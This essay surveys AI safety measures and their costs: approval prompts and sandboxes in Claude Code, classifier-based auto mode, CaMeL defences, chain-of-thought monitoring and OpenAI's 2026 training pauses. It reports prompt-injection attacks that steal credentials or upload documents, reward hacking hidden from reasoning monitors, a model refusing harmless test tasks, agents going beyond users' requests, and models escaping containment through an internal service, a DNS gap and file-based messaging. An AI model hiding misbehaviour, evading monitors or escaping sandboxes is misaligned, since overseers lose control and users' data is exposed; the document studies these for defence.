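Many programs did stop causing prompts. Microsoft counted 775,312 different programs causing them in the first months, but only 168,149 by August 2008, a fall of 78%. The share of sessions with a prompt dropped from 50% to 33%. A company whose program interrupted its customers every day had a reason to fix it, and the fixed program ran with fewer rights on everyone's computer, which protected even people who never read the prompts. UAC made this defect visible to users, who couldn't tell when a program lacked DEP or address randomization.

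Microsoft did some of the repairs itself, and its *Reducing elevation prompts in RC1* describes how it got other companies' programs working without administrator rights. For example, if an old program would run only on Windows XP, Windows could report its version as XP. People also install less software once a computer is no longer new, which may account for part of the drop in prompts. Microsoft was slower to fix its own software. Windows components caused about 40% of all prompts. They accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts at first, and for 29 as other companies improved their programs.

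By default, Windows 7 prompted users less often than Vista did. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* lists four settings, from Vista's behaviour to no prompts. The default still prompted when a program tried to change the system, but no longer when an administrator changed Windows's own settings. One reader pointed out that someone could now create a new administrator account without a prompt, and asked what would stop a malicious program from imitating the user's clicks. Another hoped the default would prompt rarely enough that people wouldn't turn UAC off.

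### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began with a similar safeguard. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Most users were programmers who could understand the commands. Even so, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, meaning that people stopped paying attention to what they approved.

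Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that people were careless. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, so they were willing to refuse some requests.

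Users could also skip every prompt by starting Claude Code with an option that has "dangerously" in its name. By mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, and 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half had written rules to approve such commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any Python code, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

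People became less inclined to approve each step as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic says experienced users did so about twice as often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had moved from checking every command to watching for trouble. Watching only works if they notice the trouble in time, which is harder with several agents running at once.

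In Vista, a prompt often meant that a program was badly written and that someone could fix it. An agent that asks to run a test is doing what the user wanted, and no outside company can rewrite it to make the prompt unnecessary. Users' annoyance therefore put pressure only on Anthropic, which had to prompt less often without removing the protection.

### Sandboxes

Anthropic first reduced the number of permission prompts by limiting what the agent could reach. Its *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox where commands can change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Within these limits, the agent works without asking for permission. In Anthropic's own use, this cut the number of prompts by 84%.

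The sandbox needs both a network boundary and a file boundary to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Suppose the instructions tell the agent to copy the user's login keys to the attacker's server. Without the network boundary, the agent could send the keys directly, and without the file boundary, it could change system files to escape the sandbox and then send them.

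A sandbox can also help when the user has been fooled. In February 2026 a member of Anthropic's security staff tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to steal login details. Claude followed them in 24 of 25 repeated tests. A check on whether the agent was doing what its user asked would have found nothing wrong, but a block on reading the file that held the login details, or on sending it out, would have prevented the theft.

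The sandbox's drawback is compatibility. Each new tool may need its own settings, and the sandbox restricts work that requires the network. Anthropic launched it as an opt-in feature that users turned on with a command.

Anthropic decided that users of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, couldn't be expected to judge commands, so it made the sandbox compulsory. Cowork ran inside a virtual machine that could access only the folders the user had chosen. At first, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent itself out of the virtual machine and kept only the agent's commands inside. Companies' security teams separately complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

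Cowork's sandbox also had a gap. Its list of approved addresses had to include Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account there. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry a token issued to the virtual machine they come from, so an attacker's key no longer works.

### Letting a classifier approve

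Anthropic's next answer was "auto mode", in which another AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions. The agent needs no approval to read files or to edit them inside the project. Most other actions go through a quick check, then a slower one if the first flags them, as in the newer misuse classifiers. The checks use the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision.

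In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first check flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones and the full system blocked 0.4%. A false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent looks for another way to do the job. It has to ask the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only about nine misses, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. A request to tidy up code, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic wrote that 17% was a large improvement for people who skipped all prompts, but arguably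 a step backwards for people who read each one carefully.

Anthropic paid for a study with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and were probably less careful, but the gap is still very large. Fatigue explains only part of it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, so most of them would have approved the command even when fresh. Prompting them less often might not have helped much.

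Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the computing power the classifier used, so the company that chose the default now paid for it. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to do this, since Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to its *Running auto mode in production*. Auto mode has a small safety cost compared with running no checks, but it saves people time compared with the prompts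 it replaced, which made it much easier to adopt than a safety measure that only takes something away from users.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Willison also described an attack that auto mode might not catch, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to install a harmless-sounding package that steals data.

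*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Anthropic had reported 17%. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which never reached the classifier. The scenarios were much harder than everyday work, so 81% isn't an estimate of what users will experience, but it does show that Anthropic's figure depends on which actions are counted.

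Results on prompt injection were better. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, with permission prompts off and no classifier, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks worked against Anthropic's latest models. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the models, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

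### Separating commands from data

Classifiers and training make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but they can't guarantee that it will fail. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, changes how the agent is built so that text it reads can't give it new commands. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to Julie:

1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to Julie.
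2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes, which contain a hidden instruction to send them to a stranger as well.
3. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The hidden instruction may distort the summary, but it can't add another email to the program.
4. Before each action, the software can apply a policy, such as whether Julie is allowed to see the information.

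*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection in the first three steps control-flow integrity, after the exploit mitigation. An attacker can still influence data, or which of the planned steps the program takes, but can't add a step to the plan.

The drawback is that the plan has to cover every contingency in advance. If the notes turn out to be in another folder, an ordinary agent can look there, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan already allows for it.

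Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which one agent hands out work to others. Each entry below gives the result without CaMeL and then with it on every agent. The industrial tasks involve looking after equipment, and the office tasks cover email, messaging, banking and travel:

| Model | Industrial tasks completed | Office tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
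| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 27.8% → 13.4% | 2.1% → 0% |

Fable 5 refused many of the harmless office tasks, perhaps because it detected that the test was built around attacks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

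Better models generally lost less performance when the CaMeL defence was added, which Peters-Gill and colleagues take as a hopeful sign. But the attacks in this test also succeeded less often against better models without CaMeL. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1 but halved the number of office tasks it completed. It lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate on the office tasks by 13 percentage points, and no attack had succeeded against that model without it. A company choosing a defence from these figures would have little reason to add CaMeL to its best model. The argument for adding it anyway is that the test used fixed attacks, and people who adapt their attacks to the target have broken into every leading model that researchers have tested this way.

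The few attacks that still worked against CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. One agent put text from a website into its instructions to another, which treated the text as a trusted command. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. This change stopped every attack but usually reduced the number of completed tasks slightly further.

Other tests found a larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, a rival defence, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison, and CaMeL's results depend on how it is set up. For example, its planner needs the format of each tool's results in advance, whereas ordinary agents can find it out as they go.

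*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that with the policies in the fourth step off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The paper reports that a newer design, RANDORI, gives nearly perfect security with no loss of completed tasks. If that holds up in real products, the losses measured for CaMeL will be a poor guide to the losses this kind of protection requires, as the early estimates were for bounds checks.

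The problem is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the planner can't predict what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the planner write long programs with about 40 branches for possibilities such as a cookie notice blocking the page. The best models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. Using extra computing power to let the planner try several times can recover some of the loss, but only if there is a way to tell which attempt worked. Attackers could also use a fake cookie notice to send the agent down a branch that led to their own website.

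This loss is far larger than any that software makers accepted for an exploit mitigation enabled by default. Anthropic's default relies on a classifier that gives no guarantee but rarely interferes with work. Microsoft made a similar choice earlier with Control Flow Guard, a loose version of control-flow integrity.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that turns off many of the features an attacker could use to get data out of ChatGPT. Web browsing works only with stored copies of pages, so no request reaches a website that an attacker controls. Users also lose Deep Research, file downloads, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks.

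OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for business customers in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, which is meant for a small group such as executives and security teams. Like Advanced Protection on Android and Microsoft's EMET toolkit, Lockdown Mode fails to protect people who don't know they need it.

For everyone else, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, such as internet access for its programming agent, and lets users decide whether to enable them. Users see the label's explanation of the danger once, when they enable the feature. This avoids approval fatigue, but users have to judge the risk before they know what the agent will read.

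### Who decides at work

An employee who skips permission prompts avoids the interruptions, but the employer suffers most of the damage if an agent then leaks source code or deletes customer records. Windows dealt with this problem by letting the managers of a company's computers set policies that, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control*, employees can't override.

The makers of AI agents provide similar controls. A Claude Code administrator can set the default mode for the whole organisation, turn auto mode off, or add actions that the classifier must never approve. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, employers can also require the sandbox, with a setting that makes Claude Code stop with an error if the sandbox isn't available. In Cowork, administrators can limit which folders the agent may open. OpenAI lets administrators assign Lockdown Mode to particular employees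 and choose which connected apps, and which actions in those apps, those employees can still use.

Neither company's announcement includes the number of employers using these controls, and Anthropic's examples are customers that wanted fewer interruptions. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. The classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, replacing manually maintained lists of permitted commands. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so stricter employers may be missing from its account.

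Anthropic was more cautious about changing the default for large organisations than for individuals. In August it left auto mode opt-in on its Enterprise plan to give administrators time to review it, and in October it promised to email them before changing the default. Individual users got a notice in the product, which may also have asked those who had already chosen another mode whether they wanted to change.

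## Safety training and readable reasoning: costs in model ability

Safety training is harder to undo than auto mode or classifiers because it changes the model itself. An employer can turn auto mode off, and Anthropic can lift some of its classifiers for a biologist it has vetted. Developers use safety training to make a model refuse dangerous requests and behave as they intend, but it can also make the model worse at mathematics or less helpful with harmless questions, and every user then gets the weaker model.

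### Measuring the loss

Researchers measure the loss by testing the same model before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training methods, writes the change as

Δ = J(after) − J(before),

where J is the model's score on reasoning tests. If Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the "safety tax". A model that falls from 60% to 55% has a tax of five points. Jan Leike's definition goes a step further and converts the drop into the extra computing power that would make up for it, but the studies below report only the points.

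Most public measurements of how safety training affects ability come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Companies that sell access to a model don't usually offer a version without safety training, and comparing two companies' models wouldn't isolate the effect of that training because the models differ in many other ways.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that the first version of InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the new training. When other developers ran similar tests, their models' scores sometimes went up.

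Users preferred a small version of InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. By this measure, InstructGPT had a negative safety cost. But Leike cautioned that the comparison left out content restrictions, which might have their own safety cost.

### Losses in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) safety-trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on a Qwen model. They made five training passes over 1,000 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal. In one version of the data, a short, fixed piece of reasoning came before every refusal, while in the other the reasoning was long and specific to the question.

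They then tested the model on three sets of mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful requests it hadn't seen:

| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's score by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. On one mathematics test, the score fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. Training on the longer examples lowered the score by only seven points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful requests. Either kind of training took 15 minutes or less on eight high-end chips, so it added very little to development compared with how much it reduced performance.

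The table also shows that reasoning training had already made the model much less safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that this was common, with reasoning models often as vulnerable as ordinary ones or more so. Part of the loss in ability that Huang and colleagues measured therefore came from restoring safety that reasoning training had removed.

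Safety training sometimes lowered a model's ability without making it safer. For another model, LIMO32B, the long examples lowered the score on a science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, from DeepSeek, lost only one point. Huang and colleagues suspected that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they were closer to the way the model already reasoned.

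Huang and another group later tested that idea. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, asked a smaller reasoning model to put the safety examples into its own words before training on them. If the new version rambled on too long or commented on its instructions, they went back to the original example. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests. The results for three sets of safety data were:

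| Safety data | Reasoning score, original wording | Reasoning score, reworded | Safe responses, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (short refusals) | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% → 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% → 98.4% |

With the short refusals, rewording reduced the loss from 39 points to nine but lowered safety by about three points. It helped much less with STAR-1, which had done the least damage. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, and that the model's reasoning got worse as they added more of the original data. They think the model may already contain the knowledge needed to identify harmful requests, so training would only have to activate it.

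Huang and colleagues called the trade-off seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but later results suggest that much of it came from the choice of examples. These experiments are also a poor guide to what a large developer loses, because the researchers trained a finished model only on a small set of safety examples, without mixing in ordinary text, which had already helped OpenAI with InstructGPT. As with bounds checks, the first published figures may reflect a crude version of the technique. But a nine-point loss is still large, and nobody in these studies eliminated the loss entirely.

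### Higher costs outside English

Reasoning tests miss losses in helpfulness caused by caution, because mathematics problems seldom trigger it. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used questions that sound dangerous but aren't. They took 100 from each of three collections and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, for a total of 1,800 prompts including the English originals. They gave each prompt to four open-weight models and to versions of the same models with the refusals removed. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which answer in each pair was more helpful.

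The safety cost in a language is the share of prompts for which the judge preferred the version without refusals. The extra cost of using that language is

extra cost = cost in that language − cost in English.

Suppose the judge prefers the unrestricted version's answer on 50% of English prompts and 60% of Korean ones. The restricted version's loss rate is then ten percentage points higher in Korean. The model may be bad at Korean, but that should affect both versions, so it should not by itself explain the difference.

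Safety training reduced model ability more in most of the other languages than in English, and in many of them it also gave less protection. In Chinese it gave about as much protection as in English, but most of the models still lost more ability. Qwen3 lost little ability in some languages, but only because its safety training hardly worked in them, much as a computer with its mitigations turned off has no overhead.

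False refusals explained most of the difference on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, both versions usually answered, but the safety-trained version tended to give less practical detail or cover less of the topic. A developer that counted only refusals or tested only in English would miss this loss, which would affect users who had no part in the decision.

The study has some weaknesses. One AI model did the translating and another did the judging. The results also show how often an answer was worse but not by how much, so a slightly less detailed answer counts the same as a refusal.

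### Open-weight models with the refusals removed

The developer of an open-weight model chooses only its default behavior. Anyone who downloads the model can modify it to remove its refusals, or look for a copy that somebody else has modified. Yoon and colleagues used such versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and describe most of the models' other abilities as intact. A user can therefore remove the refusals and still keep the training that made the model helpful.

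Yoon and colleagues don't report how many people use these versions. The number would be difficult to find out because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer has no record of it. Counting downloads wouldn't give the number of users either, since one copy might serve thousands of people and another might never be run.

The security record suggests that many people will leave a default alone if it doesn't get in their way, so safe defaults offer some protection against careless or accidental misuse. But people who want dangerous answers have the most reason to look for a modified copy of the model, and they need only one. A stack canary often protects the same person who could turn it off, whereas a refusal may protect someone else.

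### Alignment pretraining

Safety training usually comes after pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of ordinary text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried starting during pretraining. Much of what people write about AI describes it going wrong, and the researchers suspected that models learn to behave the way those texts describe.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. One model got ordinary text, another got text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and a third got ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor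 can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the one trained on filtered text and 9% for the one trained with the added documents. Memorisation doesn't fully explain the improvement, because bad choices also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The improvement also lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

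The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training, or in an extra stage at the very end, reduced the loss to two points. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but scores on some tests fell more than the average. With the documents added late, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53% to 47%. With them added throughout, the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. Because each run took about 20,000 chip-hours, the researchers trained each version only once and couldn't tell how much of these drops was due to chance.

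Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it barely reduces a model's ability and is easy to add to their existing process. Alignment pretraining needs no new design or training algorithm, and a developer can add it to a model that is nearly finished. Exploit mitigations followed a similar pattern. Control-flow integrity had a low overhead in Chrome, but it required people to change how they built software, and Debian hardly used it. But Tice and colleagues offer their argument as advice and didn't test it on developers' actual decisions.

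The method also needs harder tests. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and these models were far less capable than commercial ones. A developer who adopted the method would accept a measurable loss on familiar tests for a gain that might not carry over to long tasks or more capable models.

### What readable reasoning costs

Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching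 only what the model did.

A model might write down a plan to cheat because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, training rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only through its effect on that answer. If the developer penalises signs of bad intent in answers but not in the reasoning, the intent may still show up in the reasoning.

To keep the reasoning readable, a developer therefore has to avoid training the model on how its reasoning looks, and may have to pass up designs that do more of the reasoning in a form people can't read. It then loses whatever ability, speed or savings those options would have brought. This loss is harder to measure than the slowdown from a stack canary, because someone would have to build the alternative to measure it.

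OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures part of this loss in ability. A larger model does more calculation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, and had each one reason at different lengths. It then compared how well another model could predict their behaviour from what they wrote.

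A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power to reach an answer. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax", and its post uses the same term for a small loss of ability. If the developer gave the extra computing power to the larger model instead, that model would be somewhat more capable but harder to monitor. Under Leike's conversion, the extra computing power and the lost ability are two measures of the same tax.

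OpenAI trained each model only once and tested ability only in science, mathematics and programming. It also did not count the time users spend waiting for the longer reasoning, which could matter a lot in a product. Google found in 2009 that people searched less when results took a fraction of a second longer.

An option with less overhead is to ask the model about its behaviour afterwards, for example whether it did anything "sketchy", and read the reasoning it produces in response. The developer can limit this to suspicious cases, so the average overhead could be low, as with Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. These follow-up questions improved monitoring in OpenAI's early tests, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time.

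OpenAI also found that two of its large training runs had not noticeably harmed readability. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind the post, still warns that readability may be fragile and that a change in training methods, data or scale could reduce it.

### When training acts on the reasoning

Without that restraint, training can hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that had included such training and wasn't part of any product.

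During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training couldn't act on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

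The two increases compound. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and those not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The hacks that were mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

This makes the restraint unusually hard to keep up. Most safety measures in this history made a product look worse by slowing it down or making it refuse more requests. Here the harmful choice makes the model look better with no visible drawback, and a developer can make it by mistake.

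Cheng also warns that some models are good at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, but the test didn't exist when Google released the model. Such a model might be able to leave things out of its reasoning even if its developer had never trained on that reasoning.

### What developers have promised

Google's figures are a strong argument for leaving a model's reasoning alone, but publishing them doesn't commit the company to doing so.

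Anthropic has repeatedly trained against its models' written reasoning by accident. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that these accidents make everyone's understanding of how Anthropic's current models behave less reliable. The problem could also spread if developers train the next model on an affected model's reasoning. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's own risk report doesn't depend much on reading the reasoning, so keeping it readable wasn't a top priority. Redwood Research doesn't treat the accidents as typical of how well Anthropic carries out its safety work.

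OpenAI has called on researchers across the industry to preserve readable reasoning for as long as possible. It wrote in December 2025 that accepting the monitorability tax "may become necessary", but did not commit to doing so. It has made its record easier to check by adding monitorability results to the system cards of several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 thinking, and has released many of its tests so that other developers can report their own results. This partly addresses the problem Hastings described for laptops, where buyers can see a slowdown but not the protection that comes with it.

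Nine months after the post, OpenAI seemed to be moving the other way. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a TechCrunch article about a report that the company's new Astra model would use "recurrent depth". A model with this design can repeat some internal calculations before it writes anything, so it may do more of its reasoning outside the text. If OpenAI runs the same monitorability tests on Astra and publishes the results, outsiders will see how much readability it gave up.

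## Pauses, delayed releases and the laws that require them

OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release in August 2026, and between July and October it twice stopped training its most capable models because its safeguards had failed. It mainly lost time. A company can buy more computing power to make up for overhead, but if a rival keeps working during a pause, spending more may not recover the lost lead.

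### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another, but the models left each other messages by writing files to an internal service that supplies software components. They also reached the internet through the service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The service crashed on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

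OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) says that the company first halted research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the jobs one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, but others needed changes first, a compatibility problem that many exploit mitigations also caused.

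OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28.

There was a second reason for the delay. On August 7 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during the development of such a model, even if the company never plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public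 case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyberattacks.

On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said the new safeguards were good enough for release. It warned users that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. So Astra's users had both a later release and some false alarms.

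### The September pause

A smaller failure followed on September 20, when an agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) states in its headline that the kill switch failed.

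OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). When the company argued that the training was safe, it had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that assumption was now false.

OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The wider halt may have been shorter, because the company announced it only on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after another disclosure that day. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running throughout, so customers would hardly have noticed.

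### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now trains its most capable models offline. Each job runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, and a further barrier separates the whole group of computers from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Redwood Research and METR, another AI safety organisation, also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

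The company also built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and that output also stops if the system breaks down. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop button. The 35 seconds can't be compared directly with the two and a half hours in September, which included time people spent deciding what to do. OpenAI has dealt with the time spent deciding separately, by making its monitoring stop a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

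In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model: research, use by employees and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage. Use by employees is much riskier than research because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, and outside organisations test the most capable models. Each review can add to Leike's time-to-deployment tax, although catching a problem early may prevent a longer pause later.

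### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but doesn't say how much money it spent. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Anthropic's newer classifiers also work in stages, but Anthropic reduced their overhead to about 1%.

Several things could explain the gap. OpenAI's later checks examine a whole sequence of actions, and the system was only weeks old. The 20% is also overhead on only one part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and then the developer uses the results to adjust it. If the attempts take half of a run's computing power, monitoring them adds 10% to the total.

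The two pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, if we count the September one in full. That is far below the estimate on Arbital's 2017 page that a careful project would take 50% longer. But the 25 days leave out the extra wait for the largest run, the engineers' work and any permanent slowdown from training offline. They also leave out the work wasted on the run that reached the chatbot. OpenAI will begin a new run instead of restarting that one, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

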